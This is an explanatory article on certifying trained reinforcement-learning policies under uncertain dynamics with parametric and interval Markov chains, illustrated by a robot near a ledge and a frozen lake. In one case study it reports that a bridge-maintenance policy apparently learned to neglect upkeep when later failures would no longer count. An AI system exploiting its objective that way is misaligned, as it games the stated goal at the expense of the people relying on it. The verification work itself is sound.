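# Parametric and interval Markov chains for certifying learned policies under uncertain dynamics

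## What does it mean to certify a policy whose environment is only partly known?

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot, picks its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network trained by trial and error, most often in a simulator. To certify a policy is to prove a statement about how it will behave, for instance that the probability of ever crashing is below 20%. The proof needs a mathematical model of the environment, including numbers such as how often the wheels slip or how often a radio message gets lost. Engineers rarely know these numbers exactly. Parametric Markov chains and interval Markov chains are two kinds of model that allow for unknown numbers, and they differ in how much they retain of the connections between those numbers.

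Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) point out in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* that policies trained only in simulation are often unsafe on real hardware. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical quantities between simulated runs so that the policy trains in many versions of the environment. This can make a policy more robust, but it proves nothing about it, and ranges that are too broad may fill the training with situations that no policy could solve.

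The proofs come from a different tradition, probabilistic model checking, in which an algorithm checks a model of a random system against a precisely written requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. Researchers have since applied tools such as PRISM and Storm to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and robots. An analysis of the Bluetooth protocol involved models with more than ten billion states.

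### A robot near a ledge

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. For example, a robot crossing a wet path above a drop slips onto a ledge with probability p and otherwise reaches safe ground. On the ledge, it tries to step away from the edge but is facing the wrong way. A full step, which has probability 1−p, takes it to the edge, while another slip cuts the step short and leaves it safe. At the edge, a gust pushes it off with probability q. The slip probability is p in both places because the same wet surface covers the path and the ledge.

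A model checker computes the probability of falling by working backwards from the end. From the edge, the probability is q. From the ledge it is (1−p)q, since the robot must first take the full step, and from the path it is p(1−p)q. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.7, the robot falls with probability 0.168. In a chain with loops, the states' probabilities depend on each other, so the tool solves a system of linear equations instead of multiplying along one path.

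So far the robot has had no choices. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a Markov chain in which an action is chosen in each state before the random move. Suppose the robot on the path can either cross or go round, and going round always leads to safe ground but takes much longer. A policy determines which action the robot takes. Training that rewards speed may well produce a policy that crosses, because the reward need not reflect how bad a fall would be.

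Once the policy fixes every action, only the random moves remain, and they form an ordinary Markov chain called the induced chain. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) builds this chain for a neural policy that treats sepsis in intensive care. In each state, COOL-MC feeds the patient's features to the network and keeps only the transitions for the treatment the network selects. It builds only the states the policy can reach, so the induced chain can be much smaller than the MDP. The induced chain for the robot that crosses is the one described above, while the chain for the robot that goes round has a single move and no falls.

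The probability of falling is a reachability probability, which is the chance that a run ever enters one of a chosen set of target states, however long it takes. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) covers this along with several related quantities. Step-bounded reachability limits the number of steps. The robot needs at least three steps to fall, so its probability of falling is 0 within two steps and already p(1−p)q within three. Expected cost assigns a number to each state or move and averages the total accumulated before reaching a target. If each step counts as one unit, the expected cost until the robot is either safe or at the bottom is 1 + p + p(1−p), which is 1.64 when p is 0.4.

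Longer requirements need a formal language. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses what must happen during a single run, such as visiting three sensors in any order without entering a hazard. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts probability bounds on what happens from a given state. It can also nest these bounds, for example to require that from every state the robot reaches, it has at least a 90% chance of getting to safety within ten steps.

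Reachability covers more properties than this list suggests. The probability that a chain satisfies an LTL formula equals a reachability probability in a larger chain, built by combining the original with an automaton that tracks the formula. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) note in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* that this also holds when the probabilities contain unknowns. A method for computing the probability of falling off a ledge can therefore be used for LTL formulas too.

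### Unknown probabilities, written in two ways

Even if nobody has measured how slippery the surface is, the modeller may still know a lot about the structure of the problem. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The modeller knows the coefficients v₁ and v₂, which depend on the rover's position, but does not know the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂, which are the same at every position.

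A parametric Markov chain can represent this kind of knowledge. Its transition probabilities are polynomials in unknowns called parameters. An instantiation assigns a number to every parameter, which turns the parametric chain into an ordinary one. It is admissible only if every transition's expression, such as x² + 2y, evaluates to a number between 0 and 1 and the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1. A region is a set of instantiations, usually a box with one interval per parameter. For the robot, let p lie in [0.3, 0.6] and q in [0.6, 0.7]. The chain and the box are the running example in *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025), where the states have no real-world interpretation.

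An interval Markov chain keeps the bounds and drops the names. Each transition gets a lower and an upper limit, and each state's probabilities may take any values within their limits as long as they sum to 1. Here is the robot in both forms, with one instantiation in between:

| Move | Parametric chain | Instantiation p = 0.4, q = 0.7 | Interval chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| path → ledge | p | 0.4 | [0.3, 0.6] |
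| path → safe ground | 1−p | 0.6 | [0.4, 0.7] |
| ledge → edge | 1−p | 0.6 | [0.4, 0.7] |
| ledge → safe ground | p | 0.4 | [0.3, 0.6] |
| edge → fallen | q | 0.7 | [0.6, 0.7] |
| edge → safe ground | 1−q | 0.3 | [0.3, 0.4] |

The interval and parametric chains agree within a single state but differ across states. In either chain, if the probability of slipping on the path is 0.6, the probability of not slipping there is 0.4. But the interval chain also includes a surface where the robot slips with probability 0.6 on the path and 0.3 on the ledge. The parametric chain excludes this surface because both probabilities depend on the same p. A constraint that arises because several transition probabilities are functions of the same parameter is called a dependency. Uncertainty is called rectangular when there are no dependencies between states, so the worst case can be chosen separately for each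 state.

The dependency works in the robot's favour, because a slippery surface makes the path more dangerous and the ledge less so, and no single value of p is the worst in both places. Jansen and colleagues describe such trade-offs as typical of shared parameters. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drone carrying a payload through a windy valley, where treating the weather at each position as independent is unrealistic and may make the verdict on the drone too pessimistic. The amount of excess pessimism depends on the model, and there may be none if no parameter occurs in more than one state.

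### The certificate

Let D be the parametric chain that a fixed policy induces, R a region, and λ a threshold. Write D[u] for the ordinary chain that D becomes at the instantiation u. The certificate is the following statement:

**For every instantiation u in R, the probability that D[u] reaches a failure state is at most λ.**

Region verification means proving a statement of this form. Jansen and colleagues call a region accepting if every instantiation in it satisfies the property, rejecting if none does, and inconclusive if only some do.

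The robot's chain is small enough to check by hand. The product p(1−p) is largest at p = 0.5, and the probability of falling grows with q, so the worst instantiation in the region is p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, where the robot falls with probability 0.175. A threshold of 20% therefore holds throughout the region. A threshold of 15% holds only in part of it, such as at p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, where the probability is 0.126.

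The policy is fixed before the value of p, so the certificate covers one policy on every surface in the region R, and the robot need not know which surface it is on. If the true q is 0.9, a proof for q up to 0.7 is still correct, but it does not cover the actual surface, where the robot could fall with probability 0.225. Whether R contains the true values is a separate question, which data can answer only up to some stated confidence.

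Several other kinds of evidence resemble this certificate but are weaker, or at least different. The most familiar is a check at the best estimate of the parameters. An engineer who estimates p at 0.3 and q at 0.7 finds a falling probability of 0.147 and reports that the policy meets the 15% threshold, but if p is really 0.5, the policy does not meet it. A more sophisticated check at the same estimate has the same weakness. Gross obtains exact probabilities for the sepsis policy and contrasts them with the usual statistical estimates of a policy's value, which have variance. But the MDP was built from about 17,000 patient records, and the results are exact only for the chain with that MDP's transition probabilities.

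Another approach is to put a probability distribution on the parameters and average over it. If every point of the robot's box is equally likely, the mean probability of falling is 0.156, well below the worst case. Badings and colleagues compute a related quantity, the probability that a randomly drawn instantiation satisfies the requirement. For the robot, with a threshold of 17% on the probability of falling, this is about 92%. A designer might accept that figure in the drone example, where the mission must be feasible on, say, at least 90% of days. The drone's operators also observe the weather each morning and may choose a different policy for each day. For a robot that has one policy and always operates on the same surface, 92% is the probability that it meets the threshold at all. Averaging still has an advantage, because requiring a guarantee for every parameter value can rule out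 a drone because of one rare storm.

The statistical guarantee of Curcio and colleagues contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Their procedure draws random scenarios, each a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and simulates the policy in each for a fixed number of steps. If verification ends with no violation, then with confidence at least 1−δ, the probability that a new scenario produces a violation or performance below the promised level is at most ε. Here ε is the share of scenarios that may still go wrong, and δ accounts for the chance of an unlucky draw. Such guarantees work because a long run of good scenarios is unlikely if bad ones are common. If more than 1% of scenarios were bad, the chance of drawing 688 independent scenarios without a bad one would be below 0.1%.

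That share can hide consistent failure under rare conditions. Suppose the scenarios include different surfaces, and a treacherous one turns up in half a percent of them. The policy could fall every time on that surface and still pass at ε = 1%. A certificate over a region that contains the treacherous surface rules this out, because it bounds the failure probability for each instantiation separately.

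In return, simulation needs only a simulator, not a symbolic model, and it can handle continuous motion and complicated dynamics. On a simulated quadrotor, Curcio and colleagues verified an operating region 224 times as large as the region covered by a mathematical certificate. Simulation works particularly well for requirements over a finite number of steps. It is less suited to finding the probability of *ever* reaching a crash, because there is no final step at which to stop the simulation.

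### What a bound proves

Few chains have a failure probability as easy to maximise as p(1−p)q. Finding the exact worst case over a region is computationally hard in general, so practical methods usually compute a sound upper bound, meaning a number that the failure probability does not exceed at any instantiation in the region. If this bound is at or below the threshold, the policy is certified for the whole region.

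A crude bound for the robot shows how this works. To fall, the robot must at least slip on the path and then be pushed off the edge. If we ignore the step on the ledge, the probability of falling is at most pq, which is at most 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. This bound is sound, and it proves that the robot falls with probability below 50% on every surface in the region.

The same bound of 0.42 cannot show whether the policy meets a 20% threshold, because a bound above the threshold is compatible with both a safe and an unsafe policy. The policy meets the 20% threshold but not a 15% one, and the bound is 0.42 in both cases.

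Refuting a certificate requires an actual instantiation that violates it, such as p = 0.5 with q = 0.7 for the 15% threshold. A method that simplifies the model may produce a chain that violates the threshold but matches no instantiation of the original. Heck and colleagues call such a counterexample spurious. For example, the chain might give the same surface one slip probability on the path and another on the ledge.

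Checking a finite number of instantiations errs in the opposite direction, by underestimating the worst case. At the four corners of the robot's box, the probabilities of falling are 0.126, 0.144, 0.147 and 0.168. Someone who took the largest of these as an upper bound would wrongly certify a threshold of 17%, because the worst case occurs in the middle of the range of p. The largest corner value is only a lower bound on the worst case, which therefore lies between 0.168 and the crude upper bound of 0.42.

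The tightness of an upper bound is how close it comes to the true worst case. Unlike an unsound method, a sound one cannot certify a dangerous policy, but it can fail to certify a safe one if its bound is loose. An engineer who sees only the loose bound cannot tell whether to retrain the policy, measure the surface more carefully or look for a tighter bound.

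## How does a trained neural policy become a parametric Markov chain?

The robot's policy can be summarized in one short rule, which is to cross when it is on the path. A trained neural network comes with no such summary, so the practical way to learn what it does in a state is to run it in that state. Turning a network into a Markov chain therefore means running it in every state the agent could reach and recording what can happen next.

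### Building the chain one state at a time

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that does this by connecting trained networks to the model checker Storm. The user describes the MDP in PRISM's modelling language, which gives rules for the transitions instead of listing them all. The tool can therefore work out the transitions of a single state without building the whole MDP. The construction goes as follows:

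1. Start with a chain that contains only the initial state.
2. Pick a state that has no outgoing transitions yet and feed its features, such as position and speed, to the network.
3. Copy the transitions of the action the network selects into the chain, and ignore all other actions.
4. Add any successor states that the chain does not yet contain.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every state has its transitions.

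COOL-MC copies numerical transition probabilities, but the same steps work if the MDP's probabilities are expressions. On the path, the robot's network selects "cross", so the chain gets a transition to the ledge labelled p and one to safe ground labelled 1−p. The chain leaves out the option of going round. The ledge and the edge each offer only one action, so the chain keeps their transitions, labelled 1−p and p from the ledge and q and 1−q from the edge. This gives the robot's parametric chain. In general, if P(s, a, s′) is the polynomial for moving from state s to s′ under action a, and π(s) is the action the network selects, then the chain has the transition D(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′).

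A single parametric chain covers the whole parameter region because the network does not take p as an input. In a given state, the network selects the same action whatever the value of p, so setting p to 0.4 in the MDP and then building the chain gives the same result as building the chain and then setting p to 0.4. If the robot had a sensor for slipperiness and the network used it, the selected action could change with p, and the sensor reading would have to become part of the state.

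Parameter values that make a transition impossible also need care, because they change which transitions the chain has. At p = 0, for example, the robot never reaches the ledge. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, assume that each transition is possible either at every parameter value or at none. For the robot, any region with p and q strictly between 0 and 1 meets this condition.

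### Why states matter more than neurons

Building the chain requires running the network once for each reachable state. A larger network takes longer to run, but the chain stays the same size and Storm does not use the weights. The policy can also be a language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) writes each state as a text prompt, sends it to a language model and translates the reply into an action. It fixes the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The certificate then covers the model together with the prompt and the translation rule, and changing any of these requires a new chain.

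The number of reachable states is what limits the method. These are some of the published results for policies that select one action in each state:

| Environment | MDP: states / transitions | Induced chain: states / transitions | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 / 152 | 14 / 34 | Probability of falling into the water | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 / 39,608 | 252 / 507 | Probability of running out of fuel | 0 |
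| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 / 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 / 29,256,683 | Expected time to a collision | 470.73 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 / 112,821 | 717 / 35,045 | Probability of survival | 0.8751 |
| Three bridges | 156,579 / 50,915,203 | 27,856 / 227,468 | Probability that a bridge fails within 20 years | 0.0355 |

The taxi's chain has about 3% of the MDP's states, because a competent driver never enters most of them. In collision avoidance, the policy rules out hardly any states, because the agent and two moving obstacles can still reach all 100³ (one million) arrangements on the 100-cell grid. But the policy removes three quarters of the transitions, which let Storm check the chain on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, where the full MDP had run out. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took under four. On a 12 × 12 grid, the tool built a chain of about three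 million states, but the check failed.

The sepsis and bridge studies apply the tool to more realistic problems. Gross's sepsis policy is a network with four layers of 512 neurons that chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Its survival probability of 0.8751 is the highest that any policy can achieve in this MDP, and the lowest is 0.633. The induced chain also shows that, under this policy, 54% of patients at some point receive the maximum dose of fluids without blood-pressure drugs.

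In the case study *COOL-MC*, which shares its name with the tool, Gross (2026) trained a network to spend a bridge maintenance budget that refills every four years. Inspectors rate each bridge from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). The trained policy had a failure probability of 3.55%, although a policy with a failure probability of 0 exists. When Gross fed the network a false date, so that it always acted as if the 20-year period were about to end, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the network had learned to neglect maintenance when later failures would no longer count.

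The size of the chain also depends on the property. COOL-MC needed only 5,174 states to compute the 36% probability that any bridge ever falls into poor condition. Once a bridge is in poor condition, the outcome for that path is settled, so construction can stop there.

### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the construction to such policies. They keep every action that has a positive probability and combine the policy's randomness with the environment's:

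D(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

In one example, the policy chooses to move up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to one neighbouring state with probability 0.2. If no other action leads there, the chain's transition to that state has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

The formula also works when the transition probabilities contain symbols. Suppose the robot on the path crosses with probability 0.9 and goes round with probability 0.1. It then reaches the ledge with probability 0.9p and safe ground with probability 0.9(1−p) + 0.1, which is 1 − 0.9p. Because the network's outputs are plain numbers, the transitions remain polynomials in p. The probability of falling becomes 0.9p(1−p)q, and its worst case over the region drops from 0.175 to 0.1575.

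The original tool kept only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker compared this simplified policy with the actual stochastic policy. On an abstraction of the game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, both reached the other side with probability 0.7. But on a game in which a climber must avoid falling objects, the collision probability was 0 for the simplified policy and 1 for the stochastic one. The property sets no time limit, so a small chance of a bad move that keeps recurring can add up to certainty. A proof about the simplified policy is therefore valid for the deployed agent only if that agent also always takes the most probable action.

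The full calculation is larger and slower because rare actions lead to states that the preferred actions do not reach. In a small collision-avoidance problem, the number of states rose from 625 to 15,625 and the running time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. Both versions gave a 0.84 probability of collision within the time limit.

### Memory and longer requirements

The construction assumes that the policy is memoryless, so its choice depends only on the current state. If the robot turned back after its second slip, its position alone would not determine its next action. Adding the memory to the state solves this problem. Each state then consists of a position and the number of slips so far, and the network again has one output for each state. This makes the chain larger, since each position can occur with several slip counts.

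Memory is more useful when parameters are unknown, because an agent that has slipped several times has learned something about the surface. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the best robust policy for a set of environments may need memory or randomness. A counter is easy to add to the chain's state, but a recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of real numbers that may differ after every history. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists verifying such networks as an open challenge.

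The same idea underlies the reduction of LTL formulas to reachability. Suppose an engineer wants the probability of a near miss, in which the robot stands at the edge but still reaches safe ground. The safe-ground state is the same whether or not the robot was ever at the edge. A small automaton can track this by starting in mode 0 and switching permanently to mode 1 when the robot reaches the edge.

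The product pairs each state of the chain with the automaton's current mode. The robot moves from (path, 0) to (ledge, 0) with probability p, then to (edge, 1) with probability 1−p, and then to (safe ground, 1) with probability 1−q. A near miss now means reaching (safe ground, 1), which has probability p(1−p)(1−q). Runs that never come to the edge end in (safe ground, 0). Because the automaton is deterministic, each transition in the product keeps its probability from the original chain.

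Some formulas, such as "recharge the battery again and again", describe runs that never end. A finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting those states. For these formulas, the targets are the groups in which the automaton accepts the run. A parameter value that removes a transition could change these groups, which is another reason to exclude such values from the region.

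Marzari and colleagues warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system. It may also contain several copies of one state. An interval method can choose different probabilities for each copy, as if the surface changed whenever the automaton changed mode, and Schnitzer and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as overly conservative. A parametric product avoids this inconsistency because every copy uses the same p.

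### Checking one decision or the whole run

Much of the work on verifying neural networks checks the network without considering its environment, an approach Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a solver determines whether any of those inputs produces a forbidden output. For example, when a distance sensor detects an obstacle straight ahead, the network should never select "forward", even if the reading is slightly off.

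Step-wise verification must analyse the network's internal structure, because the set of inputs it checks is usually infinite. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time exact methods need grows exponentially with network size. Building the induced chain avoids this analysis, because it only requires running the network on one exact input per state. The resulting guarantees therefore don't cover inputs that a noisy sensor might produce, unless the model includes the noise. With continuous states there are too many inputs to run individually, so *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) also analyses the network's internal structure.

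However, a policy that is robust at every step may still reach a dangerous state as small errors accumulate. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model wrote the weights of a policy network directly and then revised them to match a list of optimal actions. In one run, the revision raised agreement with the list to 98.4% but caused the policy to violate a requirement about fuel reserves. Feedback from the model checker led to a network that met the requirement again. Safety depends on which decisions are wrong and how often the agent faces them, and only a multi-step analysis takes this into account.

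### From numbers to parameters

All of these induced chains have fixed transition probabilities. Other researchers had estimated the sepsis probabilities from patient records, and Gross largely made up the ones for the bridges. The results don't cover a hospital with different patients or a climate in which bridges deteriorate faster. Marzari and colleagues list uncertainty about the environment as another open challenge, including whether a guarantee should cover a set of environments.

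As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply region verification to the induced chain of a trained neural policy. COOL-MC turns a network into a chain, and separate methods, such as the parameter lifting of Heck and colleagues, verify a parametric chain over a region. The claim that the two can be combined is an inference, based on the fact that copying an expression into the chain is no harder than copying a number and that the result is the kind of model region verification takes as input.

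The closest work uses other methods. Schnitzer and colleagues certify learned policies in parametric environments by sampling environments and learning an interval model of each one. For a drone with 15 environmental parameters, they guarantee with 99% confidence that the probability of completing the mission is at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of environments, which is not a worst-case bound. Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, prove worst-case bounds for Markov chains that involve neural networks, but their networks predict the transition probabilities, for instance from a patient's characteristics, rather than choose actions.

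It is an open question whether the combination would work at a useful scale. Region verification is harder than checking a single chain, and Storm already took several minutes for a single check of a chain with a million states. Stochastic policies would also give the polynomials long decimal coefficients, which could slow down exact methods.

The frozen lake is a 4 × 4 grid with four holes in the ice, on which the agent moves as intended with probability 1/3 and otherwise slips to one side or the other. Gross and colleagues found that under their policy the agent can fall in from only one square, where the policy selects "left" despite a hole on that side. This is sensible on very slippery ice because there is also a hole on the right, and an agent that aims at one hole is likely to slip past both. The 14 states of the induced chain are all the states except the three holes that the agent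 never falls into.

Now let the total probability of slipping be an unknown p, the same on every square. From the dangerous square, the agent falls in with probability 1−p and slips to each side with probability p/2. It can only reach this square by slipping on the one below. As with the robot's ledge, a higher p makes that slip more likely but makes a fall from the dangerous square less likely.

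The published results determine most of the policy's actions, and the best choice on the remaining squares reproduces the published probability of 0.18. For this reconstructed policy, the probability of ending up in the water is

2p²(1−p) / (8 − 16p + 10p² + p³ − 2p⁴), for 0 < p < 1.

This gives 10% at p = 0.5 and 17.6% at p = 2/3, the value of p in the original model. The probability is below 15% at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 but rises to just over 20% near p = 0.77. A policy that stays below a 20% limit on the ice it was trained on would therefore just exceed it on slightly more slippery ice. As with the corners of the robot's box, checking only p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 would not reveal this.

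## What does an interval Markov chain lose, and when does the loss matter?

For the frozen lake, a single formula gives the probability of falling in at every value of p. Such formulas are much harder to find for large chains. We can get a bound with less computation by replacing the parametric chain with its interval version and computing the worst case over the intervals.

A bound obtained this way is sound, because the intervals include every instantiation in the region. But they also include spurious chains, which can raise the bound.

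### Computing the worst case

Let x_s be the highest probability of reaching a failure state from state s. This is 1 in the failure states and 0 wherever failure is impossible. In every other state, with l(s,t) and u(s,t) for the lower and upper bounds on the move from s to t, it satisfies the interval Bellman equation:

x_s = max Σₜ aₜ · x_t, over all aₜ with l(s,t) ≤ aₜ ≤ u(s,t) and Σₜ aₜ = 1

The numbers aₜ are fixed in an ordinary chain, but in an interval chain each state has its own small optimisation problem, which is to distribute a total probability of 1 over its successors to maximise their average value.

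Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the presence of Uncertainties*, solve this problem by sorting the successors by value. They first give every successor its lower bound. Then, starting with the highest-value successor, they raise each one to its upper bound until any remaining probability runs out. No other distribution gives a higher average, because any change the bounds still allow would move probability to a successor with a lower or equal value.

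Suppose a state has three successors with values 1, 0 and 0.5 and probability intervals [0.1, 0.4], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.8]. The lower bounds sum to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to distribute. Of this, 0.3 goes to the first successor and 0.3 to the third. The probabilities are then 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the average value is 0.65.

The robot's chain has no loops, so we can compute the bound in one pass, working backward from the end. At the edge, the worst case is 0.7. On the ledge, the highest probability of a full step is 0.7, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. On the path, the highest probability of a slip is 0.6, so the bound is 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.294.

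The true maximum probability of falling is 0.175, but the interval chain gives an upper bound of 0.294. It therefore cannot prove that the probability stays below 0.2, although it does on every surface in the region. It can prove a threshold of 0.3. At 0.15 the looser bound makes no difference, because the policy violates that threshold anyway. For this robot, the loss matters only if the threshold lies between 0.175 and 0.294.

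If the chain has loops, a state's value can depend on itself. Interval value iteration therefore starts with 0 in every state except the failure states and applies the equation to all states repeatedly, so that the values rise towards the worst case. The sorting rule makes each round fast. Without it, a tool might have to compare all of a state's extreme distributions, in which at most one probability lies strictly between its bounds. A state with k successors can have up to k · 2ᵏ⁻¹ of them. In the induced chain of the sepsis policy, states have about 49 successors on average, and a state with 49 successors can have more than 10¹⁶ extreme distributions.

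Even if each round is fast, the computation may be slow because it may take many rounds. *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains* (Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska, 2013) and *LTL Model Checking of Interval Markov Chains* (Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell, 2013) proved that the worst case can be computed in polynomial time. Both papers express the worst case as a linear program with one constraint for every extreme distribution. There are far too many constraints to write down, but the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs, can solve the program without listing them. It only requires a fast way to check a proposed solution and find a constraint that the solution violates, and sorting the successors does this.

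The argument depends on optimising each state without restricting any other, which isn't possible when states share a parameter. Heck and colleagues note that verification takes polynomial time for interval chains, whereas region verification for parametric chains is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has no real root.

### One surface with two slip probabilities

The figure of 0.294 requires a surface that only the interval chain allows, with a slip probability of 0.6 on the path and 0.3 on the ledge. This is a loss across states, since a single parameter takes different values in different states. It also loosens the lower bound on the probability of falling, which is 0.072 with intervals, although the lowest actual probability is 0.126.

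Longer sequences make the loss worse. Suppose the robot falls only after n pairs of events, each a slip followed by a full step. The true worst-case probability of a fall is 0.25ⁿ, at p = 0.5, while the interval bound is 0.42ⁿ. At n = 5 these are about 0.1% and 1.3%, a factor of 13 apart, and at n = 10 the factor is about 180.

The absolute gap also shrinks, so how much the loss matters depends on the requirement. At n = 5, the interval bound is well below a 5% limit but too loose to prove a limit of one fall in 500 runs. The absolute gap can grow too when a single mishap in many attempts counts as failure. For example, if the robot has to cross the original path three times, the true worst-case failure probability is 44%, while the interval bound is 65%.

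Loose bounds can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose a second policy takes a route with no unknowns, where the robot falls with a probability of exactly 20%. Its interval bound is then also 20%. An engineer who compares the bounds would switch to this second policy, even though the robot falls at most 17.5% of the time under the first.

The loss shrinks as the region gets smaller, so better measurements help. If the interval for p stays centred on 0.45, the bound drops to 20% once the engineer knows p to within about 0.037 instead of 0.15. The width of a statistical interval is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so the engineer would need about 16 or 17 times as much data to prove something that was already true of the original region. Parameter lifting gets a similar effect without new data by splitting the region and bounding each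 piece.

### Loss within a single state

Intervals can lose information even if a parameter occurs in only one state. In the sorting example above, suppose the three probabilities are p/2, p/2 and 1−p, with p between 0.2 and 0.8. Their ranges are exactly the intervals given there. The successors' values are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the average is p/2 + 0.5(1−p), which equals 0.5 for every p. The interval bound was 0.65 because the intervals allow a probability of 0.4 for the first successor and 0.1 for the second, although the two must be equal.

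A state with two successors cannot have this problem, because either probability determines the other. The robot's chain therefore has no loss of this kind.

When a state has more successors, Heck and colleagues can often reduce the loss by grouping transitions. In the example, a new helper state replaces the first two successors. The chain enters it with probability p, then moves to each of the two with probability 1/2. The helper state then has the value 0.5, the same as the third successor, so the interval bound becomes exactly 0.5.

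The frozen lake, where the agent slips to each side with probability p/2 on every square, has both kinds of loss. Let p lie between 0.6 and 0.7, a fairly narrow range around the original 2/3. For the policy reconstructed earlier, the worst-case probability of falling in is:

| How the bound treats p | Worst case for p in [0.6, 0.7] |
|---|---|
| One value for the whole lake (true maximum) | 18.8% |
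| A separate value for each square | 23.4% |
| A separate interval for each transition | 25.8% |

Giving every transition its own interval lets a slip to one side be more likely than a slip to the other. Helper states prevent this and lower the bound from 25.8% to 23.4%. The rest of the excess comes from letting p differ between squares, because its worst value is 0.6 on the dangerous square and 0.7 on the squares that lead to it. A limit of 20% holds for every p in the range, but neither bound is low enough to prove it.

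### When intervals lose nothing

A parameter can recur in any number of states without causing a loss, provided that the same value is the worst in all of them. Suppose every state has at most two successors, and one end of each parameter's range is the worst in every state where that parameter occurs. The worst case over the intervals then uses a single value for each parameter, so it is an instantiation of the parametric chain and the interval bound is the true maximum.

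Consider a robot that is two full steps away from a drop. If it slips on the first step, it stops safely. If it slips on the second, it slides back to where it started and tries again. Let x₀ be the probability of falling from the starting point and x₁ the probability after one full step:

x₀ = (1−p) · x₁  
x₁ = p · x₀ + (1−p)

Jansen and colleagues analyse a loop of the same shape, but with a different parameter in each state. In the example here, p occurs in both states, although a slip from the starting position ends the danger and a slip from the second only postpones it. A low p is still worse in both, because a full step makes the probability of falling x₁ instead of 0 from the starting position, and 1 instead of x₀ from the second.

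For p in [0.3, 0.6], the interval calculation therefore uses p = 0.3 in both states and gives x₀ = 0.49 / 0.79, or about 0.6203. Solving the two equations with a shared p gives x₀ = (1−p)² / (1−p+p²), which is also largest at p = 0.3, so both calculations give the same maximum. The robot on the path is different because a slip brings it closer to the fall in one state and keeps it from falling in the next.

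An engineer does not need to know in advance which case applies. The interval calculation produces a worst-case chain along with the bound, and if that chain uses the same value of p everywhere, the bound is exact.

In this loop, stopping value iteration too early can also lead to a false certificate. Starting from 0, the estimate of x₀ after six rounds is 0.6145, which is still too low. Treating it as an upper bound would certify a threshold of 62%, but the true worst case is slightly above that. A second run that starts from 1 in both states gives a valid upper bound, which is 0.6238 after six rounds, so the worst case lies between the two results.

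The second run can get stuck above the correct value if an interval includes 0. Suppose the intervals permit the robot to stay in one state forever, and the equation for that state reduces to x = max(x, 0.3). The correct value is 0.3, but every number from 0.3 to 1 solves the equation, so a run that starts from 1 stays there. Heck and colleagues avoid this by first merging each group of states in which the robot could remain forever.

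Including 0 in a transition's interval can also change the answer. *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* gives an example with two transitions whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Every chain in the model reaches a certain state with positive probability, but if the intervals include their endpoints, the minimum probability of reaching that state is 0.

### Fixed once or chosen anew

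So far, an interval such as [0.3, 0.6] has stood for a fixed but unknown probability, which suits a surface that stays the same. It can also stand for a probability that changes, for example because of gusts of wind or because the surface wears down. Sen and colleagues call the first reading an uncertain Markov chain and the second an interval Markov decision process. Under the second reading, the probability may differ each time the robot visits a state, and it may depend on everything that has happened before.

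The first reading fixes the slip probability on the path and on the ledge but still lets the two differ, so it does not restore the dependency between them. The bound for the robot is 0.294 under either reading.

For every interval chain, the two readings give the same bounds on the probability of ever reaching a failure state, as Chen and colleagues prove. The second reading lets probabilities change but also lets them stay the same, so its worst case is at least as bad as the worst case under the first reading. With no time limit, though, the worst choice of distribution in a state does not depend on how the run got there, so the worst case can use the same distribution at every visit. This gives a chain with fixed probabilities, which the first reading also allows, so the two worst cases are equal.

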